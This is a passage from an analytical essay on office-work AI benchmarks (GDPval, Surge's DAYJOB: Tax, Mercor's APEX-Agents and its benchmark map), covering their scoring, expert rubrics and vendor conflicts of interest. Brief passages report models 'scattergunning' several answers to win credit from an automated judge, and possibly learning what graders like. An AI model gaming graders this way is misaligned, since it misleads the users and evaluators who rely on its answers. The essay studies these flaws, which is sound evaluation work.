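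Model A is clearly better than the technicians, B is as good as them, and C never beats them, yet all three have the same rate. A rate of 70% also doesn't mean that a model can do 70% of the job, or even that 70% of its stage plots are usable, because the technician's version might have been poor too.

Counting ties as successes makes parity look easier to reach than it is. If two equally good technicians were compared and a fifth of the comparisons were ties, each would win 40% and have a win-or-tie rate of 60%. The rate at parity is 50% plus half the share of ties, so a model that has just passed 50% is probably still slightly behind the professionals.

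The rate also doesn't distinguish between a narrow loss and a disaster. Patwardhan and colleagues asked more experts to rate GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to the human's. The most common verdict was "acceptable but weaker than the human's". About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% "catastrophic", a category for failures such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. In another 23%, the new expert preferred GPT-5's version. An employer might tolerate many slightly weaker deliverables but not the catastrophic ones.

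Appearance matters a good deal in these comparisons. More than half of the PDFs GPT-5 produced contained stray black squares. OpenAI wrote a prompt telling the model to turn its pages into images and inspect them, which removed the squares and raised its win rate by 5 percentage points. The launch results also varied widely by file format. Claude Opus 4.1 won 48% of the time with PowerPoint files but only 14% with plain text, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory on real-world knowledge* (2025). Different occupations produce different file types, so the format may not be the cause. Clients also judge slides by their looks, so it makes sense for a test of office work to count appearance.

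### From 48% to 85%

At launch, Claude Opus 4.1 was the best of seven models, with a win-or-tie rate of 47.6%. Progress after that was quick. By January 2026, GPT-5.2 was at about 71%, as reported by Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* gives the later figures in this table:

| Model | GDPval win-or-tie rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% |
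| GPT-5.2 | about 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |

GPT-5.5 Pro, the premium version of GPT-5.5, scored 82.3%, slightly less than the ordinary one. Differences of two or three points at this level probably don't mean much.

The launch tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, don't include GDPval. For professional work they list other tests, such as AutomationBench, where the model scored 41.4%. OpenAI doesn't explain the change, but a developer has little room to show improvement on a test where its previous model reached 85%. SWE-bench Verified had stopped being useful at about the same score.

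Patwardhan and colleagues had expected to get around this. They wrote that GDPval has no upper limit because it compares deliverables, so once models beat the human professionals, a stronger model can take the humans' place in the comparison. Artificial Analysis similarly uses the public tasks to compare models against each other in blind tests, and turns the results into Elo ratings, the rating system used in chess. An early version used another model, Gemini 3 Pro, as the judge, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*.

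In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 (1,866 points), Meta's Muse Wonder Full (1,857) and Kimi K3.1 Pro (1,856) were tied for first, within the margin of error of about 26 points. Artificial Analysis anchors the scale by setting DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1,600. By the usual Elo formula, the judge would prefer Opus 5.5's work to DeepSeek's about 82% of the time. The scale doesn't include human professionals, so an employer can use it to compare models but not to judge whether any of them matches a professional.

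### Epoch AI's objection

By February 2026, models had surpassed the professionals on OpenAI's test, with little noticeable effect on the economy. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) takes this as a sign that something is wrong with the whole approach. It argues that if any benchmark could have given early warning of job automation, it was GDPval. Epoch AI estimates that measuring the human baseline alone cost about $700,000, and that the whole test probably cost millions. Epoch AI thinks the problem is that a test has to be quick to run and easy to repeat, which limits it to "clean" tasks with a definite end, whereas real jobs are full of messy ones.

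The economic half of this argument is weaker than it looks, because a delay of a few months fits slow adoption just as well as it fits Epoch AI's explanation. OpenAI designed GDPval to measure what models can do before companies adopt them, and Patwardhan and colleagues point out that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy.

There is also a duller explanation, which is that somebody has to check the work. The paper estimates how long a task takes if a professional tries the model once, reviews the result, and redoes the task if it isn't good enough:

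expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − win rate) × professional's time

A professional needs 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. GPT-5 takes about 4.5 minutes, and its win rate in this analysis is 39%. If the professional tries GPT-5 first and redoes the task when its attempt falls short, the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. That is only 1.12 times faster than working without the model. With GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of the time, trying the model first was slower than working without it.

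With GPT-5.5's win-or-tie rate of 84.9% in the same formula and the other numbers unchanged, the work goes about 2.3 times faster. A model that never lost would make it only 3.6 times faster, because review would still take 109 minutes. OpenAI also says that models complete these tasks roughly 100 times faster and cheaper than experts, but that excludes human oversight. The formula is rough, since managers review human work too and people presumably get faster at reviewing, but it suggests that near-parity on GDPval would not quickly transform office work.

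Epoch AI's complaint about clean tasks has better support, and some of it comes from OpenAI. Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the requests to less than half their length on average, removing details such as where to find particular data in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse on these versions, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. GDPval also excludes tasks that need extensive tacit knowledge, a company's own software or communication with other people. OpenAI concedes that most jobs are "more than just a collection of tasks that can be written ...", and gives the example of a lawyer who may have to talk to the client before deciding whether a brief is the right thing to write.

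### One researcher's job, February 2026

The essay proposes a cruder test, in which you take three tasks from your own job, spend 30 to 60 minutes on each trying to get a model to do it, and see whether you would use the result. The author tried this and forecast when a model would succeed.

| Task | Result in February 2026 | Chance of success by the end of 2026 | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
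| Rebuild an interactive website for an economic model | Working site, wrong numbers, missing features | 10% | Late 2027 |
| Write a newsletter article from supplied data | Readable, but with too many small errors to be worth fixing | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Move an article from Google Docs to Substack and Epoch AI's website | Main text copied to Substack, footnotes invented | 10% | Mid-2028 |

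Claude Code's website looked convincing, but the author found that its predictions didn't match the original's. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the article and got two rounds of feedback, with about forty comments in all. The feedback fixed some problems but created new ones, and the author decided it would be easier to start again. The models did worst at moving the article, which takes a person two tedious hours. Claude couldn't copy and paste the whole text, so it scrolled down the page and read it one screenshot at a time. ChatGPT's browser agent got further, but at one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent garbled footnotes to more than ten thousand subscribers.

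This was one person's judgment of three tasks, which the author had picked because they should be hard for models. The models are now several generations old. The copying result is probably the most out of date, since models have become much better at operating a computer. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6%, with partial credit, on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. The closest repeat is Hong's trial at Epoch AI in November 2026, in which every model fell short. Its tasks were different, so it doesn't settle the February forecasts, but the main finding still held after nine months of rapid progress.

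The author didn't expect to be out of work in early 2029 even if all the forecasts came true. When a model takes over one task, people spend more time on whatever it still can't do. If Claude learned to write better questions for Epoch AI's podcast, the scarce skill would become asking good follow-up questions during the recording. A list of tasks written in advance tends to miss such skills, because nobody thinks of them as separate tasks until models have taken over the rest of the work.

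### What GDPval is good for

GDPval was a much better guide to office work than the other well-known tests at the time, which were mostly exam questions and bug fixes. But it leaves out too much to justify what Tejal Patwardhan told Axios, that OpenAI could at last tell how well its models do in the real world, outside academic tests (*Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work*, 2025). Kourabi and Patel similarly think GDPval leans towards "unusually specific digital work", but still call it the best example of the move from testing abstract intelligence to testing usefulness.

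The essay's method has weaknesses that GDPval was built to avoid. Another writer with different taste might have been satisfied with Claude's article, and no one can give forty equivalent comments to every new model. GDPval gives every model the same requests and has several professionals judge each result. The requests may also be more realistic than they seem. Experts rated 89% of the tasks as well specified, meaning that the instructions were about as clear and detailed as they would expect at work.

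OpenAI trained an experimental version of GPT-5 to see whether its GDPval performance would improve, and it did. The model may have gotten better at office work in general, or it may have learned what GDPval's graders like. This doubt about the rising scores is harder to dismiss because the score alone doesn't show which happened.

Taken at face value, GDPval measures whether a model given a full brief can produce work as good as an experienced professional's. By 2026, models usually could for the sort of task it covers. It provides much less evidence about whether the model would have known what to produce, which Surge set out to test.

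### Surge's tax test

GDPval includes some tax work, such as filing a return for an invented person. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* test, released on 27 October 2026, covers only tax, and its instructions are deliberately incomplete. It follows earlier DAYJOB tests for healthcare and finance. Surge is the data vendor that employs Nick Heiner, the critic of SWE-bench and benchmaxxing.

DAYJOB: Tax has 50 environments containing 1,789 files. The median assignment has 30 files and the largest has 123. GDPval tasks average about two files, and roughly a third need none. The files in DAYJOB: Tax include tax returns, payroll records, contracts, letters from the tax authorities and a photograph of a handwritten receipt. The model has to use them to produce a return, a set of workpapers, a technical review or advice to a client.

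The important fact is often in a file that nobody has mentioned. In one assignment, a company that services industrial silos believes it operates only in Alabama, but its dispatch log shows crews at work in five states, so it may owe taxes in all of them. A model that accepts the client's belief without checking the log will prepare a neat set of documents based on a false premise.

Tax professionals wrote the assignments, the records and the grading criteria. One is an attorney who has worked for PwC, Deloitte and Exxon, and another is a tax director who specialises in complicated partnerships. Each assignment then went through three layers of expert review, partly to make sure it was solvable.

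An attempt passes if it meets at least 95% of the criteria in the assignment's rubric. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8% of the time, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 9.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 with 9.2%. If each model attempted each of the 50 assignments five times, these rates correspond to 27, 24 and 23 passes out of 250. A difference of four passes could easily be luck, so the order of the three models means very little.

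The 10.8% on DAYJOB and the 84.9% on GDPval don't show how much worse models are at tax than at other work, because the two tests define success differently. A flawed deliverable succeeds on GDPval if the human's was no better, whereas on DAYJOB it has to be nearly flawless. Suppose a rubric has 20 criteria and an attempt may miss one. A model with an independent 82% chance of meeting each criterion would pass only about one attempt in ten. Even at 95% per criterion, it would fail more than a quarter of the time. Real mistakes tend to come in clusters, so the true figures will differ, but a model with a 10% pass rate can still be producing work that is mostly right.

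Models score much higher on another tax test, Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench*, which consists of research questions about US corporate tax. Claude Fable 5.1 led it in September 2026 with 77.64%. Models did best on calculations, where the top score was about 88%. No model got above 74% on forms and filings, which are closer to what DAYJOB requires.

For tax returns, a strict threshold seems right, since a client can't file only the correct 82% of a return. But it is hard to know what score a good human would get. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches their own projects had merged, and tax advisers would surely sometimes disagree with each other's rubrics too. Because the threshold only counts criteria, an attempt could also miss two out of 40 and still pass, even if one of those misses costs the client money.

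### Anna's condo

Surge's main example is a client called Anna, who has moved out of her condo and plans to sell it. She wants to know whether closing the sale in October 2026 or in January 2027 would be better for her taxes.

The answer depends on a tax break that lets a homeowner exclude up to $250,000 of the profit from a sale. Under the usual rules, the seller must have lived in the home for at least two of the five years before the sale. Anna moved out in August 2024. Assuming that she had lived there for several years before that, the count goes like this:

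| Sale closes | Five-year period starts | Months she lived there within the period |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | October 2021 | about 34 |
| January 2027 | January 2022 | about 31 |
| August 2027 | August 2022 | about 24 |
| October 2027 | October 2022 | about 22 |

On both of Anna's dates, she has comfortably more than 24 months of residence, and the model's answer was correct about this. But each month she waits moves the start of the period forward and removes a month of residence. Around the end of August 2027, she drops below 24 months and loses the tax break. At a federal rate of 15%, losing the full exclusion would cost her $37,500.

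OpenAI's Astra didn't mention this deadline in any of its five attempts. Anthropic's Opus mentioned it in all five.

The tax professional who wrote the criterion that caught this had to know the two-out-of-five-years rule, but the model had already applied that rule correctly to both dates. The professional added experience of how such sales go. Buyers pull out, mortgages fall through, and an owner who is willing to wait from October to January may decide to wait longer for a better price or rent the place out for a while. An adviser who has seen this happen will tell Anna how long she can safely wait, even though she only asked about two dates. The professional also had to check that nothing else in the file would change the deadline, such as military service, which can suspend the five-year period.

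The criterion also has to be something that a grader can check. For illustration, it might say "States that Anna stops qualifying around the end of August 2027", which a grader can look for in the advice, whereas "Gives Anna sound advice about timing" would depend entirely on the grader's judgement. Anyone who understands the rule can write the specific version once somebody has noticed that the deadline matters, but few people would notice that themselves.

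OpenAI's engineers objected to hidden requirements in SWE-bench Verified, and the same objection could be raised here. But anyone with Anna's move-out date and the rule can work out the deadline, whereas nobody could have worked out from a bug report that a function had to be called `get_annotation`. Whether a good adviser *must* mention the deadline is still a matter of opinion. Someone might reasonably say that a client who plans to sell by January doesn't need to hear about the following August. On balance, Surge's position is stronger, since the warning takes one sentence and missing the deadline could mean a large loss. But two competent professionals can differ on this, and the rubric makes one answer the standard.

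Opus's success with Anna doesn't make it a reliable adviser. In another assignment, a separating couple asked how to divide their retirement accounts. Opus 5.5 hadn't verified whether they were legally married, but it told them they weren't and based its recommendations on that.

Some people in the trade have the opposite complaint, that tax tests are unfair to models because they provide too little information. *AI can't do accounting benchmarks are asking the wrong question*, an opinion piece in Accounting Today, estimates that about a quarter of the files needed for a return aren't tax documents but things like emails, client notes and last year's workpapers. A model without these files has less information than a human preparer would. DAYJOB includes correspondence and earlier returns, so the complaint applies to it less than to most tests. But a human preparer can also call the client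 with questions. Columbia University's DAPLab has built a test, TaxLab, in which the model has to notice that information is missing and question a simulated taxpayer. If such tests work well, they would answer part of Epoch AI's objection by showing that a repeatable test can include some of the mess of real work.

### How much work has no test

Fifty tax assignments and 1,320 GDPval tasks are a small sample of what people do for a living. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* tries to measure how much of that work benchmarks cover. Mercor, the data vendor that Brendan Foody runs, chose 29 benchmarks that require a model to do work instead of answering questions, and that leading models haven't yet mastered. A language model then matched each benchmark prompt to the O*NET tasks it resembled. Mercor counts a task as covered if at least five prompts match it, and an occupation as covered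 if it has at least one covered task.

By this measure, benchmarks cover 208 of 923 US occupations (23%) but only 924 of 18,797 tasks (5%). Counting by occupation is generous, because a covered occupation has on average between four and five covered tasks out of about twenty. Benchmarks cover 29 of 36 occupations in computing and mathematics, but only 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners and none in six of the 22 job families.

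Mercor concludes that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no benchmark coverage. The real figure is probably lower, because Mercor left out benchmarks that models have already mastered and limited the number in each job family. Mercor itself says that any incomplete list will make coverage look worse than it is. The 90% also includes much cooking, driving, lifting and nursing, which a model at a computer couldn't do anyway, so testing models on that work would reveal little.

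Mercor and Surge both sell data, and these publications help them do it. Mercor's map of untested work is also a list of tests that AI developers might want to commission, and Mercor says it hopes to help fill the gaps. For Surge, a test that the best model fails nine times out of ten is a good advertisement for its tax experts. Surge has put the DAYJOB: Tax dataset on Hugging Face, a public platform for models and data, so outsiders can dispute the criteria. Publishing it also means that the assignments may end up in training data, as SWE-bench's did.

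Mercor's map may be most useful for comparing jobs that models could plausibly do. Among these, benchmarks are more likely to cover occupations with a large total wage bill, while smaller, middle-income office jobs get little attention. For example, lawyers' work is among the best covered, but there are hardly any tests of the work of legal secretaries and court clerks, which is about as exposed to AI.

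## How lawyers build a training environment: Mercor's example

Mercor, the vendor that made that map, released its own test, APEX-Agents, in January 2026. The test gives models tasks from corporate law, investment banking and management consulting. Mercor also sells training tasks of the same kind, and it has published enough about both for readers to follow a legal environment from a lawyer's first outline to a model's final score.

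### From an old case to a data room

In the talk that Sequoia Capital published, Foody explains that lawyers from firms such as Latham & Watkins write up a scenario from a real project they worked on. They then outline the *data room*, the shared collection of documents that lawyers search during a deal or dispute. The outline covers the messages, emails and files, including the file sizes. Models help write the documents, which Foody thinks is sensible because a lawyer drafting a memo at work should be using a model too.

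For the test, Mercor had professionals act out each project. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes how one of them played the client while others took roles such as partner and associate. Over 5–10 days they emailed each other, did research, and produced the reports and spreadsheets a client would receive. Mercor calls the result a "world", and the 12 legal worlds average 161 files each. Acting out a project must cost far more than having a model work through a list, but it presumably leaves behind old drafts and half-relevant emails that nobody would think to list and that a model has to learn to ignore.

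Most of the companies are invented, and 22 of the 33 worlds contain no real ones. A lawyer can't hand over a client's files but can remember what such files look like and where the important facts tend to be.

Mercor then loads the files into copies of office software. Each world has nine applications, including mail, chat, a calendar and spreadsheets, with 63 tools between them. A tool is a single action the model can take, such as reading one tab of a spreadsheet. Mercor turns web search off to keep results repeatable, so the world has to contain everything a task needs.

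Faults in the software are easy to mistake for faults in the model. Mercor's *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026) describes a PowerPoint tool that returned nothing even when it had worked, and a PDF reader that scrambled tables with several columns. Fixing such problems, along with a few other changes to the set-up, raised a small Qwen model's average score from 22.7% to 28.7% without any training. Mercor estimates that a full pass through its training tasks would have added about as much.

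### The tanker question

The example in Foody's talk concerns an oil tanker, and Mercor's *Best AI models for corporate lawyer agents* gives the details. After an incident involving the ship M/V Red Room, the model has to work out the maximum liability of two companies, Star Tankers International Ltd. and Cooper/Jeffries Energy Corporation, under the US Oil Pollution Act. It needs a claim summary, the relevant legal authority and a survey of the ship's hull and machinery. It then has to state in a memo which company has the greater liability.

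The rubric has three criteria. The memo has to give the correct figure for each of the two companies and conclude that the two are equal. For Star Tankers, the figure has to be exactly $56,709,300.

That number is 29,847 times $1,900. The text of the Act caps liability for a large double-hulled tanker at $1,900 per gross ton, so the ship's tonnage is presumably 29,847. The cap depends on the ship, which would explain why two companies responsible for the same ship face the same maximum. But the US Coast Guard has raised the cap for inflation several times since Congress set it at $1,900, and a model that applied a later cap would get a higher figure and fail. So the lawyer who wrote the criterion also had to make sure the files made clear which cap applies, for instance by dating the incident.

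Vidgen and colleagues say that criteria should cover only what a task needs in order to count as complete. Legal tasks have between four and five on average. A more demanding rubric for the tanker memo might add criteria like these, which are invented for illustration:

| Invented criterion | Mistake it would catch |
|---|---|
| States the gross tonnage used in the calculation | A total that the reader can't check |
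| Does not add the two companies' limits together | Doubling the exposure |
| Warns that the cap doesn't apply if gross negligence caused the spill | Leaving the client to think $56.7 million is the worst case |

A careful non-lawyer could write the first two, but the last requires someone who knows that the Act has this exception and that a client would want to hear about it.

The experts wrote between 8 and 20 tasks for each world, so the work of building a data room served several tasks. They tested drafts on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro and revised the tasks to make them harder. Of the 480 tasks, 422 require only a written reply, and the other 58 require the model to create or edit a file. The model gets one instruction and cannot ask for clarification.

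### Checking the scores

According to Foody, Mercor tests a rubric by having the model attempt the task ten times and scoring the attempts. People and AI tools then check whether the scores match the quality of the work. The aim is for the rubric to rank the attempts as a human expert would.

Vidgen and colleagues also had experts who had not worked on the APEX-Agents tasks before do 96 of them from scratch. About 10% of the tasks had a minor problem in the instructions, the rubric or the accompanying data. The experts took 1.37 hours per task on average, less than the 1.70 hours estimated by the people who wrote the tasks.

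The judge, the model that marks each criterion, was originally Gemini 3 Flash. This relatively cheap model agreed with experts on 736 of 747 marks because the criteria already state the answers that take expertise to work out. Checking whether a memo includes the figure $56,709,300, for example, requires no knowledge of maritime law.

But by July 2026, some models were giving several answers to questions that had only one, which Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) call "scattergunning" in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*. The judge checked only whether the right answer was present, so a model could give three figures and get credit if one was right. In the tanker memo, it could give the total under both the old cap and the current one. Some clients might want both totals, so it is hard to tell hedging from thoroughness.

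Mercor told models not to hedge and introduced a new judge that gives hedged answers no credit. It also ran three expert audits of its tasks, added missing information to the worlds' emails and documents, and kept 80 tasks for each profession. The new judge is better at spotting hedged answers, but it wrongly rejects 8.0% of correct answers, up from 5.3% with a judge that ignored hedging. If those errors were random, a perfect answer to a task with four criteria would fail more than a quarter of the time. The best models now score too high for that failure rate to be typical, so the sample Mercor used to measure the errors probably contained an unusually large share of borderline answers.

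### Foody's argument for experts

Foody acknowledges that models do much of this work. They fill in data rooms, and an AI assistant helps the experts write tasks. But he thinks people still have to write the tasks and rubrics, because a model can't reliably mark its own work. If Anthropic wanted to improve Fable and had Fable write the criteria, perhaps half would be wrong, which is too much noise to train a model on.

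*Expert data drives model performance* (Foody, Vidgen and Robinson, 2026) describes a model missing its own mistake. GLM 4.6, an open model, had to decide whether an S corporation's payments to its shareholders complied with US tax law. Owners of an S corporation pay tax on its profits directly, and the company must treat all shares alike when it pays those profits out. GLM 4.6 found the payment records but assumed that the payments matched the shareholdings. It wrote a professional-looking memo that wrongly concluded the company was largely compliant. If GLM 4.6 had written the rubric after the same reading, the rubric might well have rewarded that conclusion.

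Still, writing a test is easier than taking it, because a model can start from the answer. For example, it can invent a data room and plant an overpayment in it. This works only for mistakes the model can come up with, not for considerations it would overlook altogether, like the deadline in Anna's condo sale.

The claim about noise depends heavily on the word "half". Take a rubric with four criteria, and compare a memo that is right on all four points with one that is wrong on all four. A bad criterion here is one that rewards the mistake:

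| Bad criteria out of four | Score of the good memo | Score of the bad memo |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |

With two bad criteria in four, the memos get the same score and the model learns nothing from the difference between them. So if half the criteria are wrong in this way, Foody is right. With one bad criterion in four, half of the gap between their scores remains, and with one in ten, 80% remains. Training would then be less efficient but could still work. Foody estimated "half" while answering a question and gave no measurement to support it.

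An irrelevant criterion weakens the training signal without reversing it, but a model's errors are likely to be consistent, which is worse than random noise. If a model always leaves gross negligence out of its rubrics, having it write ten thousand more won't help. This seems to be the best version of Foody's argument. But experts' rubrics contain errors too, so the comparison depends on whether experts or models make fewer. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6, which learned largely from material that models wrote, is a more direct test of that.

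Foody also says that measuring what lies beyond a model's ability requires humans "almost definitionally". This is true only as long as some humans are better than the model. In *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, Barton (2026) had 12 junior accountants do simplified tasks from Mercor's accounting test, and they averaged about 37%. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 attempts and took less than ten minutes each time. Eighteen months earlier, the best models had done worse than the average accountant.

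A senior lawyer with a day to write a rubric is in a much stronger position than a junior accountant doing a task, and somebody had to know the right answers to mark both sides. But on well-defined tasks, the number of people who can set a question that the best models get wrong is clearly shrinking. Another kind of expertise, knowing how a particular firm works, may last longer. Bennett and colleagues mention a banker who has to choose between a mean and a median when building a financial model. An AI model couldn't work out which one a particular bank uses just by being more intelligent, but somebody who has worked there would know.

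Heiner agrees with Foody that testing for progress beyond current models requires knowledge from outside them. He describes a test of 1,000 programming tasks, each taking an engineer 60 hours, that would cost $15 million to make. Both men's companies sell experts' work, which makes their agreement weaker evidence.

Foody does allow some exceptions:

- In mathematics, a computer can check the answer.
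- In some coding tasks, models can write usable tests, though SWE-bench shows how much can go wrong even with tests that people wrote.
- In cybersecurity, one agent can attack a system while another defends it. People still have to set up a realistic system, but they don't always have to write the grader.
- A weaker model can learn from tasks that a stronger one writes. Foody's example of the stronger model is Kimi K3, an open model from China.

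The last exception is the largest. Foody was speaking to companies that adapt open models for their own use, and those models are usually behind the frontier. By his reasoning, many of these companies could have used a better model to write their tasks.

### The training run

That exception also affects how to interpret Mercor's main evidence. In early 2026, the company Applied Compute trained GLM 4.7, the successor to GLM 4.6, on Mercor's tasks. Foody says the training used 1,800 tasks and the computing cost about $500,000. The model fully solved 4.7% of the corporate law tasks in APEX-Agents before training and 26.6% afterwards.

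*Scaling Data leads to SOTA Legal Performance on APEX-Agents* (Foody, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trained model took first place in corporate law, ahead of much more expensive models. The test has only 160 legal tasks, so the margin of error is five or six points. The model's improvement is far too big to be luck, but luck might explain why it ranked first.

Much of what the model learned was how to use its tools rather than law. Before training, GLM 4.7 often repeated broken tool calls, or gave up and said it couldn't find the right files. After training, it needed 43 steps per task on average, down from 72, and ran code in 98% of its attempts, up from 19%. A new associate who couldn't find the files would also do badly on the tanker question, and fixing that wouldn't require a senior lawyer. But the model's legal work probably improved too. In the earlier run with GLM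 4.6, the trained model spent nine steps reading the tax code, checked the payments with a script and found that one shareholder had been overpaid.

Foody also reports large gains on GDPval and on an earlier APEX test that has no data rooms, and small gains on other tests. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA barely changed, so the model didn't seem to have lost its general knowledge.

The scored tasks appear to have been held out of training. Mercor says that none of the training tasks or worlds from its first run (January, 874 tasks) or its third (September, 1,928 tasks) appear in APEX-Agents. The same is very likely true of the February training set, which was an expansion of January's and about as large as September's. However, Mercor's experts wrote both the training and the test tasks to the same format, so the result shows improvement on new cases of a familiar type.

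The February comparison is also weaker because the trained and untrained models used different *harnesses*, the software that runs a model and connects it to its tools. Foody and colleagues say that the untrained model's harness often gives better results, in which case the true gain would be larger than reported. But harnesses can affect results a lot, as they did with the small Qwen model, and it is hard to be sure which model the difference favored here.

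The September run removes most of this doubt. Working with SkyRL, an open-source training project, Mercor trained a larger Qwen model and raised its pass rate across all three professions from 16.1% to 27.3%. Most of the improvement remained when the model ran in a very different harness. The model also improved on Terminal-Bench, a test Mercor did not create. Mercor published the training script and the model's weights and test attempts, but not the training tasks, which it sells.

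These runs don't show that experts had to write the tasks. GLM 4.7 was well behind the best models of the time, so under Foody's exception a stronger model could have written its tasks. Testing this would require training a second copy of GLM 4.7 on the same number of model-written tasks. The answer matters financially because at the $2,000 per task Foody mentions for legal environments, 1,800 tasks would cost $3.6 million, about seven times as much as the computing.

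### Scores since then

When APEX-Agents came out, Gemini 3 Flash led with 24.0%. By late October 2026, Mercor's *APEX newsletter* page listed Gemini 4 Argon first, with 82.4%, followed by Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 75.5% and Claude Opus 5.5 with 73.5%. The margins of error are between four and five points. In corporate law, Mercor listed GPT-6 Astra first, with 73.4%.

These figures overstate the progress, because the September revision made the test easier to pass. Claude Opus 5 took the lead on the original version with 43.5%, according to Mercor's *Opus 5 tops the APEX-Agents leaderboard*, but scores 22 points higher on version 1.1, at 65.8%, according to Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*. Progress was still fast on the original tasks, where Qwen4 Max scored 59.1% when Artificial Analysis ran the test itself. Scores from different set-ups don't compare well either. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026)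 used the original tasks with less reasoning effort and older software, and warns against comparing its results with Mercor's.

A law firm would also care about consistency. GPT-6 Astra was the most consistent model when version 1.1 came out, solving 56.3% of the tasks on all four attempts. On many of the other tasks, it would give the client the right figure on some attempts but not others.

Epoch AI's complaint about clean tasks also applies to APEX-Agents. In Epoch's report *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on the benchmark to go along with real usefulness, but they consider its tasks too self-contained for a high score to imply full automation. Mercor's own survey supports this view, as the 92 lawyers who took part said they spend only half of their working time on core legal work and much of the rest on meetings, messages and administration.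 Foody also says that most people need other people for 60–70% of their tasks, and guesses that about 1% of tests measure how well models work with others.

Other legal tests are also much harder for models. Mercor tracks one of them, and its *Harvey LAB* page showed Opus 5 leading in August with just 17.8%.

### Files that contradict the rubric

Heiner objects that some of the test is wrong. In the examples he criticises, the files that APEX gives a model contradict the answers in the rubric, so a model that follows the evidence loses marks. He also found obvious placeholder values, and dates and places that don't exist, which can reveal to a model that it is taking a test. Mercor has several tests with APEX in the name, but Heiner's description of an agent answering questions about a set of files fits APEX-Agents.

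Real data rooms contain contradictory documents too, and a lawyer is paid partly to work out which to believe. A contradiction is a fault only if nothing in the files shows which version is right. Such a contradiction does more harm in training than in testing. In a test, a wrong rubric lowers a good model's score by a few points, but in training it rewards the model for answers that contradict the evidence it was given.

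Heiner gives examples but no count, and his employer is a direct competitor. The September revision is the closest thing to a reply, although Bennett and colleagues don't mention him. They admit that some tasks could have been more specific and say that each task now has one correct answer that a model can find in the files. Ambiguity is a milder charge than Heiner's. But Opus 5's 22-point rise suggests that faults in the tasks and software had been lowering good models' scores a lot, even if some of the rise came from Mercor's choice of which tasks to keep. Heiner was probably right about at least some of the original files. The files and rubrics are public, so anyone who doubts the revised version can check it.

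### Selling both the test and the training data

Sean Cai, who writes about the market for AI data, objects to how vendors use their tests. In *State of Data* (Cai, 2026), he describes a vendor that hires experts, uses a chatbot to generate plausible tasks and keeps the ones where the model's answer differs from the expert's. The vendor publishes these as a difficult benchmark and then sells data to improve scores on it. Cai thinks the benchmark's difficulty may reflect how the vendor chose its tasks more than the work they are supposed to represent.

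Some of this fits Mercor. Experts wrote its tasks, but they adjusted them against three leading models to make them hard. *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*, the leaderboard's own page, advertises more than 50,000 training tasks for sale. When an audience member at the Sequoia Capital event asked Foody how he prices data, he said customers want to top a particular leaderboard, and that Mercor can work backwards from what this is worth to them. If the leaderboard is Mercor's, Mercor chooses the target, decides which answers are correct and sells the training tasks.

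Mercor seems to see this as a strength. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, which announced funding at a $20 billion valuation, Foody (2026) recommends much the same sequence to other companies: "build public evals", post-train a model to cut costs, then train models for customers.

Cai has his own interests in this subject, although he opened his talk by saying that he wasn't there to push any company's agenda. He runs private benchmarks and uses them in reports on environments for AI labs. At the end of the talk, he announced that he was helping companies make money from their data and train models on it. He also argues that recorded work is worth more than the exercises experts write on request, which are what Mercor sells.

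Mercor's best defence is that the training and test tasks don't overlap and that outsiders can inspect the test. All 480 original tasks are public, with rubrics and model answers, on the *APEX–Agents* dataset page, although the leaderboard page says that the full set stays private. Publication creates the same risk of contamination as it did for SWE-bench, and Mercor's ban on training on the tasks won't prevent someone from doing so by accident. Publication also doesn't remove the conflict of interest, because a model could do better on both sets of tasks by learning what Mercor's experts tend to reward. Even Artificial Analysis' independent runs use Mercor's tasks and rubrics. The improvement on Terminal-Bench is therefore more reassuring than a bigger one on APEX-Agents would have been, because people outside Mercor wrote Terminal-Bench and decided what counts as a correct answer.

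## Does practice in one simulated company carry over to other work? Surge's CoreCraft experiment

The Qwen model's better score on Terminal-Bench after training on Mercor's tasks is an example of *transfer*, improvement on work that differs from what the model practised. It matters how common transfer is, because nobody is going to build a simulated workplace for each of the 923 occupations on Mercor's map. If practice in one invented shop also makes a model better at running servers and marking homework, a few good environments could prepare models for many occupations. Otherwise developers will need one for nearly every job.

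Surge AI, Mercor's competitor, tested this with a simulated company called CoreCraft. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) describe the experiment in *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*.

### A shop that sells computer parts

CoreCraft is a fictional online seller of PC components where the model works in customer support. The company's database has more than 2,500 records of 14 types, including customers, orders, warranties, support tickets and rules about which parts fit together. The model has 23 tools for jobs such as searching orders, processing returns and checking whether a custom-built computer would work. Each attempt runs in its own copy of the company, where a return the model processes shows up in its later searches.

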